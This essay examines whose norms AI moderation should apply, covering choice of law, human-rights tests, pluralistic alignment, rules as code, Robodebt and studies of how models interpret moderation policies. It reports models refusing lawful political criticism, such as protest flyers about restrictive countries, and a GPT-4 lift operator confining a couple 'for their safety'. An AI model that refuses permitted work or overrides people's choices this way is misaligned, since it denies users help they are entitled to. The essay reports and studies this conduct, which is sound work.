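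Choosing whose norms apply is easy for the warehouse worker's disability claim, because she lives, works and claims in one country. The slur case is harder if the writer is in Quito, the friend is in Madrid and an offended reader is in Lima. Even if all three are in Ecuador, and Ecuadorian law does not punish a slur used as an affectionate greeting, the platform may still ban the comment, just as a café may ask guests not to swear. Local law limits what the platform can allow, but it often does not settle whether a lawful comment should be allowed.

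When a local law is too restrictive, a platform can also use geo-blocking, which hides a post in the country whose law forbids it and leaves it up elsewhere. A language model, however, can apply the same restriction far beyond that country without anyone having decided that it should.

### Local restrictions that reach users abroad

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten commercial models from six companies with requests about political leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or barely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers wrote all the requests in English and sent them from Australia in March 2026, mostly to servers in the United States.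 They repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 usable answers.

| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion of a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence, or satirise it in verse | 94% | 92% |

The gap appears only in the first row. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of refusing a critical flyer or poem were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2.75 to 27.1, but even the low end is substantial.

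Models varied a great deal. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive places and 30% about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. It wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it explained that its policy applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". (The report's text and one of its tables disagree about several of the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, so their individual rates are less reliable than the averages.)

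The study shows that people in a country where criticism is lawful can get less help criticising a government that punishes criticism at home. The Oversight Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about events in China or Saudi Arabia. The study does not show that any government demanded this difference in help or that the companies intended it. The models may have picked it up from their training data, or become cautious when developers trained them to avoid risk. Concern for users' safety may also explain part of it. Among answers advising against protest, 57% mentioned risk for the restrictive places and 12% did for the permissive ones.

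Local law may not fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Models might be reacting to how sensitive a topic seems, which often but not always coincides with restrictive law.

The researchers tested writing requests, not adjudication, and they used developer interfaces, so consumer chatbots may behave differently. But a moderation system built on such a model could hold criticism of the Thai king to a stricter norm than criticism of the British one, even though its operator had chosen the same policy for both. In choice-of-law terms, the system would be applying a foreign rule without first identifying a connecting factor. An operator can test for this by submitting pairs of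 posts that differ only in their target. Separate tests are needed to learn how models judge across cultures more generally.

The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. It relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local requirements conflict with them. Geo-blocking a post is one such way, but it is imperfect because users inside the country still cannot see it.

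### The norms of the affected community

Perhaps the people a word affects should decide how it may be used. They know its history, and they are harmed when the platform leaves abuse up or deletes their jokes. For "my cholo", this would mean asking indigenous and mestizo Ecuadorians instead of lawyers in California.

But "the affected community" can mean several groups. In the case of the podcast with the Greek drag queen, a conservative majority of Greek society might want it removed for reasons that have nothing to do with protecting gay men, while the people the slur targets might want it kept. Even that smaller group will include people who have reclaimed the word and others who never want to hear it again, and a platform that consults only one association will hear only one of these views.

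The danger is greatest where a local majority rejects a minority altogether. Kazeev and Phan (2026) note in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that consensual same-sex activity was still a crime in 67 countries in 2023. A system that followed local opinion in such a place might remove a photograph of a same-sex couple holding hands. Most people who favour community norms would not accept this, so they need some limit that the community cannot override.

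### A floor of rights with local variation above it

The European Court of Human Rights applies one convention to 46 countries with different histories and religions. For decades it has left each government some limited latitude, called the margin of appreciation. When a state restricts a right, the Court decides how wide the margin should be, and then whether the state's reasons are good enough within it. The margin is usually narrower when the right is important to a person's identity or to democratic debate, and wider when European states disagree about the moral question.

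In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a publisher's conviction in England for obscenity over a schoolbook with a chapter on sex. The book circulated freely in most other member states, but the Court found no uniform European conception of morals and thought that national authorities, being in closer contact with their own societies, were better placed to judge what the protection of morals required. In *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), the Court found that Northern Ireland's criminal ban on sex between consenting men violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that opinion there was more conservative than elsewhere, but the law intruded on a most intimate part of private life, and the great majority of member states had stopped treating such conduct as a crime.

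Using consensus in this way lets minimum protections rise as societies change, without requiring judges to announce a moral theory. It also makes a minority's rights depend partly on how many governments already respect them. The result can also depend on how the Court frames the question. In *A, B and C v Ireland* (2010), most member states allowed abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did, but they had no common view about when life begins. The Court gave more weight to that lack of agreement and left Ireland a wide margin on abortions for health and well-being. Software could easily compare the laws of 46 countries, but someone would first have to decide which question to compare them on.

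A platform could copy the arrangement, with a central team acting as the court and regional teams as the states. The regional teams might get a wide margin on which local words count as slurs and almost none on criticism of politicians. The Court defers partly because national authorities answer to the people who live under their laws. The analogy is weakest here, because a regional policy team answers to its employer.

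#### The test for restricting speech

The Oversight Board uses a different device, taken from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant binds states, not companies, so the Board treats Meta's policy somewhat as a court would treat a law. A removal must pass every step:

1. **Legality.** The rule must be accessible, and clear enough for users to know what it forbids and for reviewers to apply it.
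2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve a purpose that Article 19 recognises: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. **Necessity.** The restriction must actually help to achieve that aim, and no less intrusive measure would do.
4. **Proportionality.** The benefit must justify the loss of expression.

Suppose a platform has removed the greeting "my cholo". Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs does not clearly cover it, so the rule may already fail the legality test. The aim is legitimate, because slurs can threaten other people's right to equal treatment. Necessity is harder to show, because deleting an endearment between friends protects neither of them, and a platform worried about strangers could show the comment to fewer people. If the removal passed these tests, the adjudicator would finally have to weigh the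 friends' freedom against the discomfort of people who read the thread, and the two moderators in Quito would disagree again.

The order of the steps therefore helps an automated adjudicator, because a restriction that fails an early step never reaches the weighing, and the earlier steps involve more questions of fact. They still require value judgements, such as whether a rule is clear enough. A machine that averages scores for the four steps would misapply the test, because a good aim cannot make up for a rule that nobody could understand.

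The test leaves less room for local custom than the European margin. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, has rejected the margin of appreciation as a way to judge restrictions on free expression. It also holds that a restriction meant to protect public morals must not rest on the principles of a single tradition. A platform could still reach different results in Quito and Lima, but it would have to justify them with different facts, such as how people in each city use the word, and not simply with stricter local taste.

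### Who writes the floor

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI reflect the range of people's values instead of an average. Two papers at a 2026 workshop on the subject differ on where the limits should come from.

Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to meet a fixed minimum standard. A system should be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it should be accurate, honest and lawful. By lawfulness they mean predictable rules that apply to everyone, not obedience to every statute. Within this standard, they accept two kinds of adaptation. The system can follow local language and manners, and on real trade-offs, such as individual freedom against duty to family, it should present the range of reasonable views. It should not help with practices that violate the standard, such as bribery, even where they are normal.

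They argue that following people's preferences would help bad institutions survive. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and still hate the practice. A better example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on the job is never justifiable.

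An obvious objection is that this floor is a product of one culture, the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popularity: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the system represents as true, and lawfulness against how evenly rules apply.

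This reply works better for facts than for rights. Kazeev and Phan expect the floor to stop AI from endorsing caste segregation, but an accurate, honest and law-abiding system could still endorse a lawful form of it. A competence requirement could count segregation's measurable bad results against it, but Kazeev and Phan accept that when people dispute which results count, choosing between them is a legitimate value trade-off. To rule out segregation reliably, the floor would need a commitment to equality, which no benchmark could supply.

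Mushkani (2026) argues in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that debate over values starts too late, after someone has already fixed the categories. He calls this problem ontological flattening, in which a system turns a disputed, local meaning into a technical label that looks neutral and is difficult to challenge. In one of his own projects, community groups proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and many of their answers were neutral. People preferred images from the model trained on these comparisons to the original model's more often than not, but the training method relied on majority votes for one image or the other, so it had no good way to learn from an answer of "neither".

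A platform that surveyed every country in Latin America about "cholo" would make the same mistake if it offered only the answers "slur" and "not a slur". Mushkani proposes giving the people affected some power over the categories themselves, an approach he calls procedural pluralism. He distinguishes this from outcome pluralism, in which a system offers diverse answers built on categories that those people never approved.

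Neither paper responds to the other, but each suggests a reply. Kazeev and Phan warn that negotiation among people whose values violate the floor may endorse those values. Mushkani can answer that his procedure also excludes claims that deny others equal standing, provided that someone records the reason and allows an appeal. He could add that "competence" is also a category, and ask who chose the results that define it. Kazeev and Phan could reply that they want the floor published in numbered versions that affected communities can challenge.

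Both accept a floor and allow challenges to it. They disagree about whether the procedure or the floor should give way when a fair procedure produces a result the floor forbids. Mushkani acknowledges that his case for procedure rests on thin evidence. It draws on 11 expert interviews and three related projects, and he has not tested whether his proposed audits improve anything.

Both proposals leave an adjudicator with unanswered questions. "My cholo" is neither inaccurate nor dishonest, so Kazeev and Phan would presumably treat it as a legitimate trade-off and have an AI present the reasonable views. That suits a chatbot, but a moderator has to leave the comment up or take it down. Mushkani's approach suggests who should have a say in changing the slur list, and he distinguishes having a say from having the power to decide. A workshop in Quito whose advice the company may ignore is only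 consultation. If the company needed the participants' consent to put "cholo" back on the list, the participants would have real power, and the company would need a fair way to combine their votes when they disagreed.

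## Writing norms that a machine can apply

Suppose the platform has consulted people in Quito and decided that a slur may stay up when friends use it affectionately, unless it demeans somebody. Someone still has to put this policy into a form that software can apply. The main options are program code, a written policy given to a language model, a set of decided cases, and a structured argument that ranks the values in conflict.

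| Form | The slur policy in this form | What a standard loses |
|---|---|---|
| Code | If the word is on the list and the writer is not describing themselves, remove the post | Any circumstance that the programmer did not foresee |
| Policy text | Remove slurs that demean people, but allow affectionate use between friends | Consistency, because models can read "demean" differently |
| Decided cases | "My cholo" stayed up, and these ten other posts came down | The reasons, unless somebody records them |
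| Ranked values | When free expression conflicts with protection from insult, free expression wins | Differences of degree between cases |

One system can combine these forms. For the warehouse worker's disability claim, code could compare her earnings with the limit, and a written policy with examples could guide the judgement about her pain.

### Rules as code

Rules as code is the practice of writing legal rules as software that computes the result. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes an early success from the 1980s, when researchers encoded the British Nationality Act in the logic language Prolog. Governments followed much later. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began its Better Rules programme in 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, and the French public finance administration has coded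 parts of its tax law in the language Catala.

A clause from Australia's Social Security Act shows how a translation works. Youth allowance, a benefit for students and other young people, falls when the recipient has other income, and the government calculates it fortnight by fortnight. Under point 1067G-H23 of the Act, as it stood until December 2020, income counted "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". For wages, a programmer could write:

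```
def fortnight_that_counts(wage):
    return fortnight_containing(earliest(wage.date_earned, wage.date_received))
```

People earn wages when they do the work, usually before they receive the money, so for most wages the function returns the fortnight in which they did the work. The programmer also has to decide what the function does when nobody knows the date of the work.

That question reached the High Court of Australia in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026). Matthew Chaplin worked irregular hours at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance. His payslips covered weeks from Monday to Sunday and gave only his total hours and pay, but his benefit fortnights ran from a Thursday to a Wednesday. Every second payslip therefore straddled two fortnights, and the department could not always tell in which of them he had done the work. On one reading, the department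 had to leave such income out altogether. The Court held that the department had to count it in the earliest fortnight in which it could be satisfied that he had earned, derived or received it. Here that meant the fortnight in which he was paid. The code becomes:

```
def fortnight_that_counts(wage):
    dates = [wage.date_earned, wage.date_received]
    proven = [d for d in dates if d is not None]
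    return fortnight_containing(earliest(proven))
```

The extra line determines who bears the cost of missing timesheets, so it is more than a technical repair. A programmer who had to deliver the system before June 2026 would have chosen a reading without the Court's help, perhaps by accepting whatever the software did with a blank date.

People encoding other laws have faced similar choices. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act differently from one another unless they first agreed on key terms. It also reports that researchers found interpretive "micro-choices" in the rules on French housing benefits.

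Language models are reducing the work of translating rules into code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a system that turns legal provisions into Python, so that compliance officers can trace each piece of code to its provision and test it. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggests that better models could eventually turn entire legal systems into programs. This would save a great deal of labour, but a model that translates point 1067G-H23 still has to choose a reading, and its output may not show that other readings were possible.

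A programmer can handle a standard such as "unfit for work" in two ways. She can replace it with a numerical threshold, such as a pain score above seven out of ten, which turns the standard into a rule. Or she can keep the standard by having an official decide the value question and enter the answer in a field, from which the code calculates what follows.

### Robodebt

An agency can also encode a different test from the one in the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used software to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that the software spread each person's annual income, taken from tax office data, evenly across the year and compared it with their fortnightly benefit records. For many people, the alleged debt came from the difference between this average and the income they had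 reported while on benefits, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. Her annual income of 13,000 dollars averages 500 dollars a fortnight, so the software would wrongly flag her for hiding 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or 6,500 dollars in all. Averaging gives the right figure for every fortnight only if someone earns the same amount all year, and many casual workers do not.

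The legal objection, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, was that the benefits agency had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot show. In practice, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Act's provisions on calculating income. The government raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

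Dates were also missing in Chaplin's case, but the High Court's method uses a date that the evidence supports, while Robodebt relied on an assumption about people's work patterns.

Robodebt is weak evidence against rules as code, because averaging was central to the government's plan and not a programmer's mistake. Publishing the code might even have helped. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who compared the code with the Act would have seen that the software divided a year's income by the number of fortnights, whereas the Act required a date for each amount. This comparison works because the Act is fairly precise on this point. If an agency replaced "unfit for work" with a pain score, experts could object to the number but could not prove it wrong by arithmetic.

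### Policy text as a prompt

A language model can apply a policy written in ordinary words, so nobody has to reduce "demean" to a list of conditions. Developers already use written principles in training. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers. A platform can more simply put its policy in the model's prompt. This keeps the policy flexible, but the model has to interpret it.

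*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a vague rule can fail badly. The researchers told GPT-4 that it operated a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model read "harm" broadly and decided to keep them shut in the lift for their own safety.

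#### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues propose a way to measure how much room a rule leaves for interpretation. They imagine a set of reasonable interpreters, each of whom uses some strategy to read the rules and then judges whether a scenario complies. A strategy is reasonable if it relies on the text, has legal or practical support, and leads to reasoning without contradictions.

For a ruleset *C* and a scenario *s*, let *P*(*y*) be the share of interpreters who reach judgement *y*, such as "complies" or "does not comply". The measure of disagreement is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

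*D*(*s*) = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

With twelve interpreters and two possible judgements, it takes these values:

| Split | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 9 to 3 | 0.81 |
| 6 to 6 | 1 |

For the 9 to 3 split, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The larger group contributes −0.75 × log₂ 0.75 = 0.31 and the smaller group −0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 0.50, for a total entropy of 0.81 bits. A single dissenter among twelve produces 0.41 bits, so the measure is sensitive to small minorities. Nine votes to remove a post and three to keep it give the same entropy as three to remove it and nine to keep it.

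The drafter then looks for the ruleset that does best in its worst scenario:

*C*\* = arg min over *C* of [ max over *s* of *D*(*s*) + *λ*Ω(*C*) ]

Ω(*C*) is a penalty for undesirable rulesets, such as those that are too long or too far from the original wording, and *λ* sets its weight. Suppose one draft policy produces splits of 12 to 0, 12 to 0 and 6 to 6 on three test posts, while a second produces 11 to 1 on all three. The first has the lower average score (0.33 against 0.41), but the second does better on the objective because its worst score is 0.41 instead of 1. A drafter who looked only at averages could choose a policy that makes decisions on one type of post close to random.

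A drafter can reduce disagreement without changing the cases by either rewriting the rule or telling every interpreter which strategy to use. He et al. adapted twelve strategies from American legal practice. "Narrow" and "Broad" are the familiar readings by text and by purpose. The other ten are more specific. Under "Negative Implication", for instance, a list is exhaustive. If a slur policy allows self-referential and empowering uses, this strategy would prohibit using a slur to greet a friend, while "Broad" would probably allow it.

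#### What five models did with 56 principles

To test this, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution as rules and collected 5,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the chatbot's answers complied. They first judged 1,000 of the conversations against all 56 principles, then all 5,000 against the five principles that had caused the most disagreement.

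On 20 of the 56 principles, at least one of the five models dissented from the majority in more than half of the scenarios. The rate was highest for the principle that answers should recognise a right to equality and fair treatment (94%), followed by the principle that they should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit (86%). A single dissenter is enough to count towards these rates, but the models were often more evenly split on equality. Their votes on that principle had an average entropy of 0.81 bits, and a 4 to 1 split has only 0.72, so many votes must have been 3 to 2.

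Naming an interpretive strategy usually reduced disagreement. When every model used "Negative Implication", entropy on the equality principle fell from 0.81 to 0.55, though with "Narrow" it fell only to 0.79. No strategy worked best for every principle. For the one about humanity's benefit, "Surplus Meaning", which assumes that every word adds something, was the only strategy that resolved more disagreement than it created. Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly, but not every rule. A platform that doesn't specify a strategy therefore gets the model's default reading, which isn't neutral and may change when the platform switches models.

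#### Rewriting rules until interpreters agree

The rewriting experiment used a single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, and treated the twelve strategies as twelve interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five principles on which the interpreters disagreed most. In one version, the smaller model saw three difficult conversations and wrote ten candidates per round, and the program kept the candidate with the lowest average disagreement. In the other, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for agreement and 20% for staying close to the original text. Both versions minimised average disagreement over a set of hard conversations, which is a simpler target than the worst case in the formula. Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the principles' meaning.

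These are the best revisions that passed the check, with their entropy on the 5,000 conversations:

| Original duty | Entropy | Revised duty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
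| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but the first three revisions replace a positive duty with a prohibition. A strict reader might fail a pancake recipe under the original rule because it does not oppose torture, but nobody would fail it under the revision. Part of the improvement probably comes from such easy cases.

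The method without reinforcement learning did worse. On four of the five principles, most annotators did not agree that its revision kept the original meaning. It replaced the duty to minimise long-term risks with a duty to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", and interpreters can easily agree on whether an answer contains one.

A panel made from one model can also miss disagreement. On the equality principle, the twelve strategies produced almost no disagreement within Qwen2.5-32B (0.03 bits at most), although five different models disagreed about it almost every time. A drafter who used only the single-model panel would have judged the most disputed principle in the set to be clear.

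A deeper objection is that low disagreement may only mean that the drafter has hidden a contested choice in the wording. "Remove every listed slur, whoever uses it" would bring the entropy on "my cholo" close to zero, but people would still disagree about whether the comment should come down. The drafter would have decided that question before the case arose. Robodebt's formula was also unambiguous, since everyone who divides the same income by 26 gets the same answer.

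He and colleagues accept much of this. They write that ambiguity sometimes reflects a legitimate trade-off, since vague wording can let legislators with different views agree on a statute and leaves room for unforeseen circumstances. They also acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches what the rulemaker intended. They argue for consistency because current AI training has nothing comparable to the appeals and precedent that courts use to control vague words, which makes vagueness riskier in AI training.

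This is a better reason to measure disagreement than to minimise it. If the interpreters disagree about whether a draft slur policy covers slurs used as affectionate greetings, the drafters know they have a choice to make, and can either make it openly or deliberately leave it to a person. Software that simply rewrites the sentence until the disagreement score falls makes that choice for them.

### Instructions against examples

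Common-law courts work partly from decided cases, and a model can do the same if its prompt contains earlier decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with giving the model policy text. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its policy, then tested models given Bluesky's label definitions alone, up to 3,000 words of policy, or ten past decisions for each label plus ten safe posts.

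The table shows results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the policy, recall is the share of violations the model caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Moderator | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Full policy text | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy text | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
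| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own system | Not applicable | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The best model performed almost equally well with text and with examples, but examples cost 2.7 times as much and made Gemma 4 more than six times slower. The figures are imprecise because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy, so a single post moves recall by about four percentage points. The correct answers also came from the researchers, who are not professional moderators.

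When the models had only the names and definitions of the labels, they flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the rate of flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. A drafter who shortens a policy to make it easier for a machine to apply may therefore lose the exceptions that protect harmless posts.

Models also did much worse when they were given the past violations most similar to the new post, as a lawyer would look for the most similar precedent, than when they were given typical ones. They flagged too many harmless posts, especially as rude, probably because the similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had labelled, with no equally similar posts that it had allowed. To judge "my cholo", a model would need examples of friendly greetings that stayed up as well as insults that were taken down.

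Even well-chosen examples don't explain why each case was decided as it was. If "my cholo" stayed up, the example doesn't show whether the reason was friendship, the mildness of the word or local usage, so a model may apply the same result to a sarcastic comment about a politician. A court's judgment gives reasons, so later judges can work out which facts mattered, but Majumdar and colleagues gave the models labels without reasons. Some of the labels were also questionable, since human reviewers found no violation in 16% of a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled.

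A written policy still needs interpretation. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, one model classed a crude insult to Christians as "intolerance" and the other classed it as "rude". Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

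A platform could also train a norm into the model, but this makes the norm harder to replace. Llama Guard 4, a model trained on its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts. Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt raised its score to 0.24, but the general model its developers built it from scored 0.44.

#### Whether the model uses the criterion

A model can make the correct decision without applying the policy, simply by reacting to how unpleasant the post looks. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* by giving four models the same content under different criteria. One criterion concerned offensive surface language, another the author's harmful intent, and a third whether the text contained usable instructions for causing harm.

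Cases are informative when two criteria should give different answers. A user who asks how to kill someone and escape punishment shows harmful intent but provides no instructions, so the request should fail the criterion about intent and pass the one about instructions. Llama 3.1 marked it as failing both. Where these two criteria conflicted, the four models gave the right pair of answers in only 6% to 17% of cases from a set of real chatbot conversations, and in 22% to 53% of cases from three other datasets.

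Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from another model's ratings. In a check on 200 examples, these answers matched the majority of five human annotators 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. The tested models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better. A platform whose rules distinguish demeaning uses of a slur from affectionate ones should not assume that its model applies the distinction just because it is in the prompt. It can test this with pairs of posts that contain the same slur but differ in intent.

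### Arguments that rank values

Value-based argumentation puts the conflict of values into the encoding itself. It builds on a framework by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, in which a case consists of arguments and of attacks between them. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, apply it to compliance decisions, including one about a doctor who helped patients to die. The law in that country forbade assisting suicide but made an exception for acts intended to relieve pain. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

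1. **List the arguments and their attacks.** "The doctor acted for profit" faces an attack from "the doctor took no payment".
2. **Settle the factual attacks with evidence.** If the doctor took no payment, the argument about profit fails.
3. **Find the conflicts that facts cannot settle.** "Causing death to remove pain is not murder" and "causing death is always murder" attack each other. They are rival readings of the law, and Ceci and Bianculli link one to personal freedom and the other to social security.
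4. **Apply a ranking of values.** If personal freedom ranks higher, the attack on the doctor's reading fails and that reading stands. If social security ranks higher, the opposite happens.

If a comment called a friend "my cholo", the argument "the comment contains a slur, so remove it" would rest on protection from insult, and "the writer meant it affectionately, so leave it" would rest on free expression. Evidence that the friend had taken offence would count directly against the claim of affection, without any need to rank the two values. If the friend was pleased, the decision would depend on which value ranked higher. An outsider could then see exactly where a value judgement entered the decision, which is difficult when the norms are written as a prompt and often impossible when they are written as code.

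A simple ranking cannot account for degree. If free expression always outranks protection from insult, it prevails whether the insult is trivial or devastating. Drafters can add conditions under which the order changes, but they must then foresee the circumstances that matter, as a programmer does. If Berlin was right about such choices, no fixed ranking will suit every case.

Ceci and Bianculli are most interested in decisions that people make before they act. Their other example is a cryptocurrency firm that processed payments for sanctioned groups and later received a large fine. Such a firm weighs profit against the chance of a penalty, as a passenger might ride without a ticket if the fare is more than one euro, the fine is ten euros and inspectors catch one rider in ten. It may then pick whichever reading of the law permits what it already wants to do. Ceci and Bianculli think that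 software needs to represent this reasoning to explain compliance decisions, since breaches can be mistakes, gambles or acts of conscience. A judge should not consider whether the firm was likely to get caught, but a compliance department that built such a model would have to decide whether it may ever recommend a profitable breach.

Ceci and Bianculli acknowledge that practical applications have not adopted the framework and are mostly designed as if everyone obeys the rules. The framework also allows people with different rankings to reach different, equally rational conclusions. If the two moderators in Quito each entered their own ranking, the software would keep the comment up for one and remove it for the other.

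## Collecting and combining judgements that conflict

A platform has to leave a comment up or take it down, even when two moderators disagree about whether free expression matters more than protection from insult. Combining their conflicting judgements into one decision is a form of aggregation. Companies do this on a larger scale when they train a moderation model. They usually pay several people to label each example, then treat the majority's choice as the "gold" label that the model should learn to reproduce.

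### Whom to ask

A gold label can almost completely hide a minority's view. Suppose a fifth of all raters belong to a group that finds a certain joke harmless, while everyone else finds it toxic. If the company draws five raters at random for each example of the joke, the group will be the majority on only about 6% of the panels. A model trained on the majority labels learns that the joke is toxic, and those labels contain little sign that anyone disagreed.

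Real data show a milder version of this. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, with five people rating each comment. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic. The raters were 74% White on average. A standard model trained on the combined labels made predictions that missed White raters' scores by 0.87 points on a 0-to-4 scale and Black raters' scores by 1.12.

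Some developers go further and discard examples that raters disagree on. Bao, Huang and colleagues object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that this removes the cases where values conflict and teaches models to imitate a consensus that does not exist.

Asking the people a word targets is an effective remedy only if they agree with one another more than a general panel does.

### Disagreement among the people a slur targets

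Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with three English slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 people through the researcher networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Six people rated 100 posts containing the n-word, six others rated 100 with the f-word, and nine rated 100 with the b-word. Every rater belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word they rated.

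The raters judged whether each use was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory and whom it targeted. They also said whether they would want a model to report the post as hate speech, once if its author belonged to the group and once if the author did not.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. They treat 0.80 as high.

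| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom does it target? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

None of the figures is close to 0.80, but the negative one may exaggerate the disagreement. Alpha corrects for chance, so it can fall to zero when nearly all raters give the same answer, and here most raters probably wanted to report outsiders who used the n-word.

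Some of the disagreement was also about facts. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. More context would have helped there. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the raters, and several traced their views to where they grew up and whom they had lived among. One interviewee, as a trans person, did not reclaim the f-word at all and saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. More context would not have helped with that disagreement.

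Twenty-one people from AI networks cannot represent three communities, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that they do. But disagreement among even a few informed members is enough to show that belonging to a community does not guarantee agreement on the label. A panel of indigenous and mestizo Ecuadorians would know far more about "cholo" than a panel in California, but its members would probably still disagree.

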